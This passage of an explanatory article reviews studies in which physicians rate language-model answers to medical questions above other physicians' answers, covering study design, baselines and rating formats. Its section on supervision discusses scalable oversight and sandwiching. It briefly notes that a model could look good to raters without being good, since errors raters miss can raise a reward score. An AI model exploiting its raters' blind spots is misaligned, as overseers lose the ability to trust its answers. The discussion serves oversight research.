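# Medical question answering in which physicians rate model answers above physicians' own

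## What these studies compare, and why model training depends on it

Since late 2022, researchers have run studies in which a language model and physicians answer the same medical questions, and other physicians judge the answers without knowing who wrote them. In several of these studies, the judges preferred the model's answers. *Toward expert-level medical question answering with large language models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians' answers to 1,066 consumer health questions with those of Med-PaLM 2, a medical version of Google's PaLM 2 language model. Physician raters preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers on eight of nine measures of quality. Ayers and colleagues reported something similar in 2023 for ChatGPT, using 195 patient questions from a social media forum. According to the review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*,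 their evaluators rated 78.5% of the chatbot's answers good or very good, compared with 22.1% of the physicians' answers.

Physicians rate model answers above physicians' own in many studies, but not all. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, three evaluators (one beginner, one advanced and one expert) compared ChatGPT's and physicians' answers to real questions about drug therapy. Each evaluator chose the physicians' answers in at least 97% of cases.

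A typical consumer question is "How serious is atrial fibrillation?" It comes from HealthSearchQA, a set of 3,375 commonly searched health questions. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2022) assembled the set in *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* for Med-PaLM, the predecessor of Med-PaLM 2. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. The person asking might be a healthy 40-year-old after one brief episode or an 80-year-old with heart failure, and the writer can't tell which from the question. The reply is a long-form answer, meaning free text of a paragraph or more, in which the writer decides what to include and the reader may act on it. A good answer explains what the condition can lead to and which symptoms need urgent care, without terrifying someone whose case is mild.

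### Why an exam score is not enough

Before these studies, the usual measure of a model's medical ability was a multiple-choice exam. The standard one, MedQA, uses questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. One question describes a 65-year-old man with high blood pressure and a heart murmur and asks which of five options is the most likely cause. The model picks a letter, and a program grades it.

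A multiple-choice mark is objective, but it leaves out most of what makes the atrial fibrillation answer good or bad. The model chooses from listed options, so it never has to work out what is worth mentioning. It also can't lose marks for omitting something or for including one dangerous sentence in an otherwise sound paragraph.

The gap between exam scores and the quality of long-form answers was large when Singhal and colleagues first measured it. Their starting model, Flan-PaLM, scored 67.6% on MedQA, more than 17 points above the previous best. Yet clinicians judged only 61.9% of its long-form answers to agree with scientific consensus, compared with 92.9% of clinicians' answers. The version of a model with the highest exam score also may not be the one people would want to consult. Med-PaLM 2's top MedQA score, 86.5%, came from a variant tuned on MedQA alone, while the version for consumer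 questions scored 85.4%. The difference was larger for OpenAI's GPT-4, with 86.1% for the base model and 81.4% for the production version.

Researchers ask people to judge long-form answers on several separate questions, each called a rating axis. The Med-PaLM 2 comparison used nine, including "Which answer omits more important information?" and others on reasoning, agreement with medical consensus and the likelihood of harm. Raters compare the model's answers with the physicians' answers, which are called the physician baseline. Researchers also use blinding, which means hiding from raters who or what wrote each answer, because raters' beliefs about the author can affect their ratings. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, online participants gave higher marks for empathy to answers they believed a physician had written, regardless of who or what had actually written them.

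### Two ways for experts to train a model

These ratings matter to more than the people who buy or regulate medical chatbots, because developers use the same kind of judgment to train the models.

Experts can train a model by writing demonstrations, which are answers for it to imitate. For Med-PaLM, Singhal and colleagues asked five clinicians to write exemplary answers to a sample of consumer questions. The clinicians then discarded the question-answer pairs they thought made poor examples, generally because they felt unable to produce an ideal answer, for instance where nobody knows the relevant facts. The team used the remaining forty examples to learn a "soft prompt", a short run of numbers that goes in front of every question, and left the network unchanged. This raised the model's agreement with scientific consensus to about 93%, level with the clinicians.

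The discarded questions show the limit of training on demonstrations, which works only when the expert can write the answer the model should give. The model has nothing to imitate when the expert can't answer, and a model that imitates faithfully will also leave out anything important the expert forgets.

Preference training requires less of the expert, who reads two answers and picks one. *MedArena* (2026) illustrates how little information a single choice contains, although its purpose is to rank models. Clinicians enter their own question, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one, a tie or neither, optionally adding a reason.

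No collection of such choices can cover every answer that a model might write. Developers therefore usually train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer raters would prefer. In the standard form it assigns each answer a number r, and developers fit the numbers so that

P(raters choose A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

If two answers have the same r, raters are equally likely to choose either one. If answer A's r is higher by 1, raters would choose it about 73% of the time. The developers then train the language model to write answers that get a high r. Nothing in the formula is specific to medicine. An error that the rater does not notice doesn't lower an answer's r, and may raise it if the error makes the answer sound more decisive.

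Preference training thus relies on experts being able to recognise the better answer, even one they could not have written. People can often do this. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues used people's choices between summaries to train a model to summarise Reddit posts, and its summaries were rated above those the posters had written themselves.

When physicians prefer a model's answers to those of other physicians, there is less reason to train the model on physician-written answers like those in the comparison, because the raters would judge a model that imitated them to be worse. Some physicians might still write better answers if they had more time or clearer instructions. Training the model on raters' preferences between answers can still work, but only if the raters can still tell which answer is better.

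### The supervision question

If experts prefer the model's answers to their own, can they still tell its good answers from its bad ones?

"Physicians' own" is slightly loose, because the raters preferred the model's answers to those of other physicians. Three of the 15 physicians in the Med-PaLM 2 rating pool had earlier written answers for the baseline, but Singhal and colleagues made sure that nobody rated their own work.

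More importantly, raters in a study with a physician baseline compare a model's answer with a physician's, while raters in preference training typically compare two answers from the same model. These may be equally fluent and equally long and differ in a single dose. A physician could prefer the model's answer to a colleague's nearly every time and still do no better than chance at picking the better of two such answers. Testing that ability would require pairs of model answers for which something other than the rater's choice, such as a guideline or a stronger panel, determines which is better.

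People often treat three different claims as one: that raters prefer the model's answer, that the answer is more correct, and that the model knows more than the rater.

*Human vs. artificial intelligence* shows that agreeing on which answer is better is different from agreeing on whether it is correct. The three evaluators' agreement on the better answer was 0.94 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Their agreement on whether an answer contained factually wrong information was only 0.49. The expert found errors in 55.7% of ChatGPT's answers and the advanced evaluator in 32.9%. The review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* reports that higher ratings for empathy sometimes went with lower agreement with scientific consensus and more potential for harm. Even Med-PaLM 2 did worse than the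 physicians on one axis, inaccurate or irrelevant content.

Measuring correctness requires a standard other than the rater's preference, such as a known diagnosis. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 83 studies, which found no detectable difference in performance between generative AI and physicians overall, but that AI performed worse than expert physicians. The reviewers judged 76% of those studies to be at high risk of bias, and models have improved quickly, so the result could well be different for today's systems. The meta-analysis measures correctness rather than preference, so it can't replace the preference studies or be replaced by them.

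A model can know more than its rater and still answer badly. Flan-PaLM is probably an example. Forty demonstrations cannot have taught it cardiology, so it must already have had most of the knowledge behind Med-PaLM's better answers. A tidy, complete-looking answer may also win over a reader who knows more than the model but is reading quickly. Supervision is hard when the model knows more than the rater, because the rater may have no way to see what is wrong with an answer, whereas a rater who knows everything the model knows can check it with enough patience.

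People rarely keep to these distinctions in public debate. In September 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and the investor Vinod Khosla argued in the medical journal JAMA, after reviewing hundreds of studies, that AI already outperforms physicians at five basic medical tasks. They added that in cognitive medical work, AI alone would probably serve patients better than a physician would, with or without AI. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, objected that some of the studies were only simulations and that some contradicted the conclusion, according to IT之家's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026). Whether patients do better is a separate claim, and a blinded preference for written answers is only indirect evidence for it.

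### From health advice to sandwiching

The supervision question predates Med-PaLM. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra suggested that researchers in AI alignment, who try to get AI systems to do what people intend, should practise on models that could already outdo a particular group of people at a particular task. Her opening example was health advice. The training data for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, included a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies. The model seemed capable of giving better advice than a sick person would get from strangers on Reddit or Facebook, though nobody was yet suggesting that it could beat doctors. But by default, it continued a text much as a random internet user might.

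Cotra wanted "fuzzy" tasks, meaning tasks whose results no program can adequately score. Go does not qualify, because wins and losses are enough to train AlphaGo Zero, even though it probably makes moves that top players could not reliably recognise as good. An answer about atrial fibrillation has no final score, so people have to provide the training signal, and the model may be capable of more than those people can demonstrate or even recognise. Cotra knew of no published work in which a model had outperformed its trainers' evaluations, which is harder than outperforming their demonstrations.

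Cotra proposed an experiment called sandwiching. Researchers choose a model that is better at a task than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts try to train or steer the model until it does as well as it would under the experts' supervision. The experts only check the result at the end. The non-experts represent everyone in a future where no human expert is better than the model.

One commenter on the post thought the most likely failure was a system that looks good to its supervisors without being good, which would make human feedback a poor final test of success. Cotra agreed that this was a major problem and endorsed keeping the experts' data out of training altogether. Another commenter worried that the problem would be too easy, because one could simply train GPT-3 on expert medical advice. That objection is fair as long as the expert advice is better than what the model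 could otherwise give, but the preference studies cast doubt on that.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into a research design. Scalable oversight means supervising a model on tasks where unaided people cannot reliably judge its work. In their design, non-experts keep adjusting the model until they are convinced that it performs well. Experts then compare it with a model trained under their own careful supervision. Researchers repeat the cycle until they can say how often the oversight method fails and how harmful the failures are likely to be. Crediting Cotra, they again use medical advice as an illustration, asking whether a group of non-clinicians could get only appropriate advice out of a language model without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. They left that as a thought experiment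 and ran their own trial on other tasks.

Singhal and colleagues cite this work in the Med-PaLM 2 paper and write that highly specialised raters and scalable oversight will be crucial as models approach physicians' level. Doctors had been the natural choice for the more capable group in sandwiching experiments, but on consumer questions ordinary physicians were starting to look more like the less capable group. Specialists were still the more capable group, since both specialist and generalist raters preferred their answers to the model's about 60% of the time on a small set of hospital questions. For the case in which no group is more capable than the model, Cotra had offered little more than a working assumption that methods that let weaker judges match stronger ones have a good chance of continuing to work when there are no stronger judges.

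### The main studies, 2022 to 2026

Med-PaLM appeared in December 2022. Ayers and colleagues published their forum comparison in 2023, and Google announced Med-PaLM 2 in March of that year, though its journal version followed only in January 2025. Later in 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, which scores answers on tens of thousands of medical criteria, as The Decoder described in *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. *MedArena* appeared in March 2026, as did *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* by Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026), which compares blinded with unblinded ratings. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), on diabetes counselling, followed in April, along with HealthBench Professional by Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026), which uses tasks from clinicians' own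 work. Two studies from June 2026, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) and one in Nature Medicine that TechTarget covered, had physicians compare models only with one another, so neither has a physician baseline.

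## Obtaining the physicians' answers

For a physician baseline, researchers can collect answers that physicians have already written for another purpose or ask physicians to write new ones. The quality of the answers depends on who the writers are, what kind of reader they write for, how much time and pay they get, and whether they may look things up. It also matters whether researchers collect one answer per question or several.

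The time physicians spent on each answer varied widely between studies. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, two experts in weight-loss surgery took about 87 seconds per answer to patients' questions. The physicians in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, who answer colleagues' questions at a hospital drug information centre, typically took 30 to 120 minutes by their own rough estimate, or about 20 to 80 times as long. Patients preferred GPT-4o's answers to the surgery experts' by 64.9% to 18.5%, whereas evaluators almost always preferred the drug information physicians' answers to ChatGPT's. The studies also used different models, readers and questions, so the opposite results can't be attributed to time alone.

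### The forum study of 2023

In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) used existing answers from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where anyone can post a medical question and volunteers reply. The forum had about 474,000 members, and its moderators check health professionals' credentials and label their replies. The researchers would have preferred messages from real clinics, but ChatGPT did not then comply with HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and removing identifying details might have changed the questions.

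The team randomly drew 195 exchanges from October 2022, each with a question and a verified physician's reply. If a physician had replied twice, the team kept the first reply. On 22 and 23 December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release, they pasted each question into a fresh ChatGPT session and saved the answer.

Five health professionals, all co-authors, rated the answers. Three of the five judged each exchange, for a total of 585 evaluations. They read the question and both answers, which appeared in random order and without phrases such as "I'm an artificial intelligence", and said which answer was better. They then scored each answer from 1 to 5 for quality of information and for empathy.

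The evaluators preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of the 585 evaluations. The team had planned the sample to detect a gap as small as 45% against 55%, and the observed gap was far larger.

| | ChatGPT | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length | 211 words | 52 words |
| Mean quality (1–5) | 4.13 | 3.26 |
| Answers below "acceptable" quality | 2.6% | 27.2% |
| Mean empathy (1–5) | 3.65 | 2.15 |
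| Answers "empathetic" or "very empathetic" | 45.1% | 4.6% |

In one example that Ayers and colleagues printed, a person had splashed bleach in an eye and was afraid of going blind. The physician replied in three short sentences that the person would probably be fine, should flush the eye, and could ring Poison Control. ChatGPT explained how to rinse the eye, said to do it for at least 15 minutes, and described which symptoms needed immediate attention. All three evaluators preferred ChatGPT's answer. The physician probably knew how to rinse an eye but, as a volunteer answering strangers, saw no need to explain how.

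In another case, someone had run into a metal bar and had a headache and a sore neck. The physician listed the warning signs that should send the person to an emergency room. The three evaluators gave this reply a higher average score for quality than ChatGPT's (4.67 against 4.33), but all of them preferred ChatGPT's answer, which scored twice as high for empathy. The physician did better on a question about a cough that had lasted for weeks, suggesting a particular medicine and raising the possibility of mild asthma. Only one of the three evaluators preferred ChatGPT's answer to that question.

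Someone who posted on r/AskDocs in October 2022 would usually have got a reply from ChatGPT that health professionals preferred to the volunteer's. This finding is useful to the many people who get medical advice from forums. It doesn't show that ChatGPT answered better than a physician could, or better than a patient's own physician would. The volunteers had no medical records and no prior relationship with the person asking. More than a quarter of their replies were rated below "acceptable", so on those questions ChatGPT could do better without giving a good answer.

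The study also can't establish that the chatbot was more accurate, because the evaluators did not check accuracy separately, although they could consider it when scoring quality. When Ayers and colleagues looked only at physicians' replies of above-median length, the preference for the chatbot fell to 71.4%, and for the longest quarter it fell to 62.0%. Length itself may explain some of the drop, but the drop also suggests that physicians who took more trouble would have narrowed the gap.

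*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, a later replication with online participants, supports this reading. It coded the content of both kinds of reply and found that the chatbot's had more validation, more encouragement to follow up, and more medical and emotional information. They were also less directive and seemed less hurried. A volunteer who wanted to could add most of this in another ten minutes.

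### Reusing the forum

The forum is public and free, so other researchers have also used it. Brooks, Blankson and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses Across Geographic Regions*, recruited 52 physicians between March and May 2025. They started from 300 recent, highly rated physician replies on r/AskDocs, kept 86 that were clear and general enough, and picked 20 at random. They then put the corresponding questions to GPT-4.0 and Meta AI. Each participant received three questions and ranked the three unlabelled answers to each from 1 (best) to 3 (worst).

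Someone with no preference would give each source an average rank of 2. GPT-4.0 averaged 1.63, Meta AI 1.83 and the physicians 2.53. GPT-4.0's answer ranked above the physician's in 118 of 150 cases, or 79%, almost the same as the 2023 figure.

The physicians' replies ranked last in every experience group. The 28 participants with less than five years in practice gave GPT-4.0 an average rank of 1.58, and those with 10 to 15 years gave it 1.56. The nine with more than 15 years gave AI answers an average rank of 1.75, against 2.62 for physicians' answers. This most experienced group may have been slightly harder to impress, but nine people ranking three questions each are too few to tell. Brooks and colleagues ran no statistical tests on the subgroups. Their regional results are weaker still, since Europe and "the Americas" (separate from North America) had one respondent each. The sample was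 also mostly young and male, with surgeons as the largest specialty, and the invitation told people that the study compared physicians with AI.

The second study does add a new set of raters. The evaluators in 2023 were five of the paper's co-authors, who might have hoped for a particular result. Fifty-two outsiders from several continents reached much the same verdict, so the preference probably isn't peculiar to those five. Reusing the forum also lets researchers test newer models on questions in patients' own words, with a similar baseline each time.

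Adding new raters does not make forum replies a stronger baseline, and ten studies finding that people prefer chatbots to r/AskDocs volunteers would only confirm that one preference. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026) took 50 recent questions from the forum, each with its most upvoted physician-tagged reply, and had four medical practitioners score those replies alongside answers from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They described the replies as examples of what the public can read online, "rather than as benchmarks of physician performance". They could not check the volunteers' credentials themselves and did not know their specialties or experience.

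Another drawback of public replies is that the models may have been trained on them. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (2026) argues that this mattered little because the models train on so much text, and that copying the physicians would, if anything, have made the chatbots less empathetic.

### Asking physicians to write new answers

The Med-PaLM team commissioned physicians' answers as its baseline. The preprint of the Med-PaLM 2 paper, *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023), states that the physicians had no time limit and could use reference materials. They were told to write for a lay reader of average reading comprehension, but the instructions described no clinical setting or particular patient. Each question was answered by one physician.

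This is a fairer test than the forum because the writers knew that they were writing for a study, knew roughly who the reader was, and could check their facts. The physicians also had no time limit, but they evidently did not use the extra time. On a set of 140 questions, their median answer was only 337.5 characters, or about 55 to 60 words, which is hardly more than the volunteers on Reddit wrote. Med-PaLM 2's median was 794 characters.

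The instructions given to the physicians may partly explain why their answers were rated lower. As Singhal and colleagues point out, the physicians saw no examples of answers that raters would consider good or bad. A physician who knew that raters would ask which answer "omits more important information" would probably have written more. The physicians also had no clinical scenario to work from, which is a problem because a physician used to asking about a patient's history may see little point in listing every possibility for an unknown reader, as the model readily does.

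*Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* came closer to a best case. Six senior diabetes specialists at major UK hospitals, each with at least ten years' experience, answered questions about diabetes. They received a full case file with the patient's background, treatment and glucose readings, and they too had no time limit. The researchers suggested that each write 150 to 250 words per answer, but the specialists wrote 73 on average. One averaged about 40 words and another 191.

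A system built on GPT-5.1, whose answers averaged 211 words, scored 4.37 out of 5 for overall quality, against 3.58 for the specialists, and outscored each of the six. Using generalists or giving the writers too little information can't explain this result. Lack of effort still might, because the researchers had asked the specialists to write as they would to a patient in routine practice, where they evidently keep their answers short.

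Instructions can also make the comparison fairer by restricting the model's answers. In *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions*, Bulla, Scocco and colleagues (2025) took 20 questions from a Brazilian YouTube channel about the retina. They gave retina specialists and four chatbots nearly the same instructions to be concise and ethical and not to recommend procedures without an examination. Gemini's answers were not concise until the researchers changed its settings. The baseline combined answers from three specialists with the channel's own replies. The median quality score was 9 out of 10 for ChatGPT 4.0 and 8 for the specialists.

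The lowest-scoring expert answer, which scored 1, was a reply to a viewer who described an elderly father with bleeding in his eyes. The father had given up laser treatment because it hurt and still insisted on riding a motorcycle. The reply advised a consultation, thanked the viewer for commenting, and added: "Don't forget to share our videos so we can help more people!" Its score counted toward the physicians' average, although the reply is clearly not the best a retina specialist can do.

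### One physician or several

Collecting several answers to each question lets researchers measure how much clinicians differ. With only one, they can't tell whether a poor answer is due to a hard question or a careless writer. For *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), a primary care physician and two nurses each answered the same 40 patient messages, and the researchers checked which themes all three had included or left out. If clinicians disagree widely about what belongs in a reply, a model's reply isn't necessarily wrong when it differs from one clinician's.

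Having several physicians answer each question also makes it possible to compare a model with the best physician instead of an average one. Dennstädt, Schmerder and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model*, did this for 50 questions that had come up in radiation oncology departments. Three senior radiation oncologists, all unpaid volunteers from the research group, answered every question. They could search the literature and chose how much detail to give. They were told to imagine a colleague asking, so they wrote for a professional, not a patient. The model was a medical version of Llama 3 that a hospital can run on its own computers, and the researchers told it to be very brief.

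The physician who had asked each question rated its answers. The model's answer was at least as good as the experts' average on 27 questions (54%) and at least as good as the best expert's on 19 (38%). It was worse than all three experts' answers on nine questions and better than all three on two. Overall, the model did not differ significantly from the experts' average, but one of the three experts did significantly better than the model.

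Comparing a model with the best of three experts is a stricter test than it looks. If the model and the experts were all equally good and never tied, each would come first on 25% of questions, so the model would beat the best expert only that often. In the forum comparison, ChatGPT beat a single volunteer's reply 78.6% of the time. If the comparisons were independent, it would beat all of three such replies about 49% of the time (0.786³). A strong ChatGPT answer would tend to beat all three, so the comparisons wouldn't be quite independent and the true figure would probably be higher, though it couldn't exceed 78.6%.

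In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, the human answers came from a hospital drug information centre, where a team of physicians and pharmacists drafts each reply and a senior physician must discuss and approve it. This is the strongest human baseline of the group. The centre's replies easily beat ChatGPT's with a median of 77 words against 186, so short answers can win if they contain what the reader needs. The model they were compared with was weak, however. The study tested GPT-3.5, in German, on professionals' questions about particular patients, and the evaluators could nearly always tell which answer was the chatbot's.

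Ben Shitrit and colleagues gave their human writers a similar amount of support. The writers were researchers trained to review the literature, so this isn't strictly a physician baseline. They could search any public medical source, and they matched their answers to the models' in layout, length and style. They cited 411 papers across 25 difficult cases. The physicians who had submitted the cases rated the human answers about the same as the models' overall, but higher for reliability, clarity and new information. The models were GPT-4o, o1 and OpenEvidence, a medical search tool, and newer ones might do better. Still, much of the models' advantage in other studies seems to depend on human writers putting in little work. HealthBench Professional tested the same idea more recently, giving its physicians unlimited time.

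### Keeping the model out of the baseline

A physician in 2026 who has to answer fifty questions will be tempted to ask a chatbot. Dennstädt and colleagues, Bulla and colleagues, and Ben Shitrit and colleagues all told the physicians writing answers not to. Researchers who collect recent forum replies can't control whether the physicians used one.

Even light use of a model could spoil the comparison. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors answered patients' questions either on their own or starting from a model's draft. When they could edit the draft directly, they changed only 34 of 144. They said they often left advice alone if it was "not completely wrong", even where it differed from their own practice. A baseline made this way would mostly be the model's own text.

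Some researchers use no written answers from physicians. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians judged whether each chatbot answer was at least as good as one that a board-certified physician in the relevant specialty would write. This avoids comparing chatbots with answers that physicians wrote in a hurry, but each rater imagines a different answer, and probably a better one than most colleagues would send.

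### Do physicians write like this at all?

A physician might object that this comparison tests physicians at something they rarely do, against a system built for it. Physicians mostly talk to patients, so they can ask questions, watch the patient's face, and correct a misunderstanding when they notice it. They can't do any of this when they type a single reply to a stranger.

In *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, which pools 13 studies, ChatGPT had a 73% chance of seeming more empathetic than a human practitioner in a head-to-head comparison. Every study the reviewers found used text alone, and they note that text is still a fairly small but growing part of health care.

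Google's work on AMIE, a research system that conducts whole consultations, allows a partial test. For *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), primary care physicians and AMIE each interviewed actors playing patients by text chat, after the physicians had practised with the interface. In August 2026, Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, moved the contest to video calls, the usual form of remote care. Ten physicians and AMIE worked through 100 scenarios with 15 actors. Other physicians rated AMIE as good as the ten or better at taking a history, diagnosis, management and physical examination. The actors preferred AMIE's way of assessing and explaining their condition, but they preferred the physicians for rapport and partnership. (The physicians had their cameras off, because AMIE has no face to show, so even this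 was not quite their normal way of working.)

The objection seems right about warmth. Typing probably hides much of what physicians do well with patients, so empathy scores from text studies shouldn't be given much weight as a measure of bedside manner. The objection seems weaker as an explanation for the rest of the gap, since AMIE kept up with the physicians on clinical skill when both could speak.

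Another reply to the objection is that the reader gets only what the physician typed. Someone worried about bleach in an eye can't use what the physician knew but left out, and neither can a developer who wants demonstrations for a model to imitate.

That reply is convincing for deciding which text to give a patient or a model, but not for deciding whether physicians can still supervise models. The volunteer who wrote only "flush the eye" would very likely notice the mistake if a chatbot recommended rinsing for only ten seconds, so a low score for a physician's own answer is poor evidence that the physician can't judge the model's.

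### A checklist for judging a baseline

- Did physicians write the answers for the study, or did the researchers find them somewhere? If they found them, the result applies to that place.
- Does the writers' specialty match the questions?
- Did the writers and the model get the same information about the patient, the reader and the desired length?
- How long did the writers actually spend, and how much did they write? A generous time limit says little by itself.
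- Did they have a reason to make an effort, such as pay, a colleague's review or a real patient waiting?
- Could they look things up, and did anything stop them from using a chatbot?
- How many physicians answered each question, and is the model up against their average or their best?
- Which model did they face, and how old is it now?

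## Rating answers one at a time or in pairs

Raters can judge the model's and physicians' answers one at a time or in pairs. In independent rating, the rater reads one answer and scores it on a fixed scale. In pairwise comparison, the rater reads two answers to the same question and, on each axis, picks the better one or calls a tie. The Med-PaLM 2 team used both formats and got results that seem to contradict each other. Physicians who rated the answers singly found the model's about as good as other physicians' answers, while physicians who saw them in pairs preferred the model's by a wide margin.

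### Twelve questions about one answer

The form for rating one answer at a time comes from the 2022 Med-PaLM study. Singhal and colleagues held focus groups and interviews with clinicians in the UK, the US and India to find out which questions to include. Three clinicians then tried the form on 25 answers from each of three question sets, and the team revised the instructions until the clinicians rated answers similarly.

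A clinician using the form sees a question and one answer, with no sign of who wrote it, and goes through twelve axes:

- One axis concerns scientific and clinical consensus. The answer can agree with it or oppose it, or there may be no consensus to compare it with.
- Two concern harm. The clinician imagines that a patient or a doctor acts on the answer, and estimates how bad the physical or mental harm could be (from none to death) and how likely it is.
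- Six ask for any evidence of correct comprehension, recall and reasoning, and separately for any evidence of incorrect comprehension, recall and reasoning. A long answer can easily contain both a right fact and a wrong one.
- Two ask whether the answer contains anything it shouldn't and whether it leaves out anything it shouldn't. If so, the clinician also says whether the fault has great or little clinical significance.
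- The last asks whether any of the information is wrong or inapplicable for a particular demographic group.

Nine clinicians used the form to rate answers to 140 consumer questions, 100 of them from HealthSearchQA. Only one clinician rated each answer. (Lay raters had a separate form with just two questions.)

| What the clinician reported | Med-PaLM's answers | Clinicians' answers |
|---|---|---|
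| Agrees with consensus | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| Could cause some harm | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| Likely to cause harm | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| Some correct comprehension | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Some correct recall | 95.4% | 97.8% |
| Some correct reasoning | 93.5% | 97.7% |
| Some incorrect comprehension | 5.0% | 2.3% |
| Some incorrect recall | 16.9% | 3.6% |
| Some incorrect reasoning | 10.1% | 2.3% |
| Inappropriate or incorrect content | 18.7% | 1.4% |
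| Missing content | 15.3% | 11.1% |
| Biased information | 0.8% | 1.4% |

The exact match on consensus is partly luck, since a rate near 93% on 140 answers has a margin of error of about four points. The journal version gives the model 92.6%, a difference of less than one answer. The three rows on correct comprehension, recall and reasoning are even weaker evidence of any gap, because a single correct fact is enough for a yes.

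About 26 of Med-PaLM's 140 answers contained inappropriate or incorrect content, compared with two of the clinicians', which is far too large a gap to be chance. Flan-PaLM, the model Med-PaLM was trained from, did slightly better at 16.1%, so the extra training had not reduced this kind of error. It had reduced omissions, from 47.6% to 15.3%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the training taught the model to give more detail, which leaves less out but creates more chances to be wrong.

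Clinicians found inappropriate or incorrect content of great clinical significance in 10.7% of Med-PaLM's answers and in none of the answers written by clinicians. Yet they thought only 5.9% of Med-PaLM's answers could cause any harm. Because one clinician filled in the whole form for each answer, there must have been about seven answers in which the rater saw a fault of great clinical significance but no possible harm. Both ratings could be right, since an answer can be badly wrong about something the reader won't act on. But they suggest that a low harm score is poor evidence that an answer is free of serious mistakes.

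### The same form for Med-PaLM 2

Singhal and colleagues evaluated Med-PaLM 2 on the same 140 questions and twelve axes. Three physicians from a pool of 15 rated each of Med-PaLM 2's answers. Each physician-written answer had only one rating, so the statistical tests used one randomly chosen rating for each model answer.

The results were close on almost every axis. Raters found that 91.7% of the model's answers and 92.1% of the physicians' agreed with consensus. They saw no possible harm in 93.3% of the model's answers and 92.9% of the physicians', and no important omission in 88.1% and 87.1%. The largest gap was again on unwanted content, with 90.0% of the model's answers free of inaccurate or irrelevant information, compared with 97.1% of the physicians'. None of the differences on the twelve axes was statistically significant, including this one (p = 0.076).

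This does not show that the two were equally good. Singhal and colleagues call the analysis "largely underpowered", meaning that it had too few answers to detect differences of the size they saw. The physicians also passed 92.1% of the time, which left so little room for a higher score that even a clearly better model could look the same on this form. By a rough calculation that treats the ratings as independent, a model would have needed a true pass rate of about 99% to have an 80% chance of showing a significant advantage on consensus.

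### Two answers side by side

Singhal and colleagues responded by asking more questions and changing the format. They drew 1,000 questions at random from the same sources, mostly from HealthSearchQA, added the original 140 and removed duplicates. This left 1,066 questions, each with one answer from Med-PaLM 2 and one from a physician.

A physician rater saw the two answers in random order, again with no sign of who wrote which, and answered nine questions about the pair. Random order is a sensible and easy precaution. When *A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering* (Hosseini, Sin and colleagues, 2024) used two language models to judge such pairs, swapping the order changed the verdict in 17% of cases, though human raters may be less affected by order.

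The team reduced the twelve axes to nine by merging the separate questions about correct and incorrect comprehension, recall and reasoning. The rater now says which answer "demonstrates better recall of knowledge" instead of looking for right facts and then for wrong ones. The team also dropped the follow-up question about clinical significance.

A display fault hid the answers in eight cases, so the results cover 1,058 pairs. Four of the nine questions ask for the better answer and five for the worse one. In the table, "better" always means the answer with the more favorable rating.

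| Axis | Med-PaLM 2 better | Physician better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflects consensus | 72.9% | 11.8% | 15.3% |
| Reading comprehension | 56.9% | 9.6% | 33.5% |
| Knowledge recall | 80.1% | 8.8% | 11.2% |
| Reasoning | 73.0% | 8.4% | 18.6% |
| Less omission of important information | 64.0% | 6.3% | 29.7% |
| Less demographic bias | 4.3% | 1.3% | 94.3% |
| Lower extent of possible harm | 41.8% | 6.4% | 51.8% |
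| Lower likelihood of possible harm | 44.5% | 6.7% | 48.8% |
| Less inaccurate or irrelevant content | 14.1% | 26.6% | 59.4% |

Raters favored the model's answer more often than the physician's on the first eight axes. On the ninth, they said the model's answer had more inaccurate or irrelevant content in 26.6% of pairs, and the physician's in 14.1%. All nine differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

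Only the ninth of the nine questions asks directly about false statements, and it groups them with irrelevant ones, so a wrong dose and a harmless digression about diet count the same. Readers can't tell from the 26.6% how often the model's answers included false statements and how often they included only irrelevant ones.

### How both results can be true

The two rating methods conflict most clearly on agreement with consensus. Physicians who rated answers one at a time found that 91.7% of the model's answers and 92.1% of physician-written answers agreed with consensus, a negligible difference. When raters compared answers in pairs, they said the model's answer reflected consensus better 72.9% of the time and the physician's 11.8%.

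The two results fit together if most answers on both sides are acceptable. Suppose that the single rates also hold for the larger set of questions. Then:

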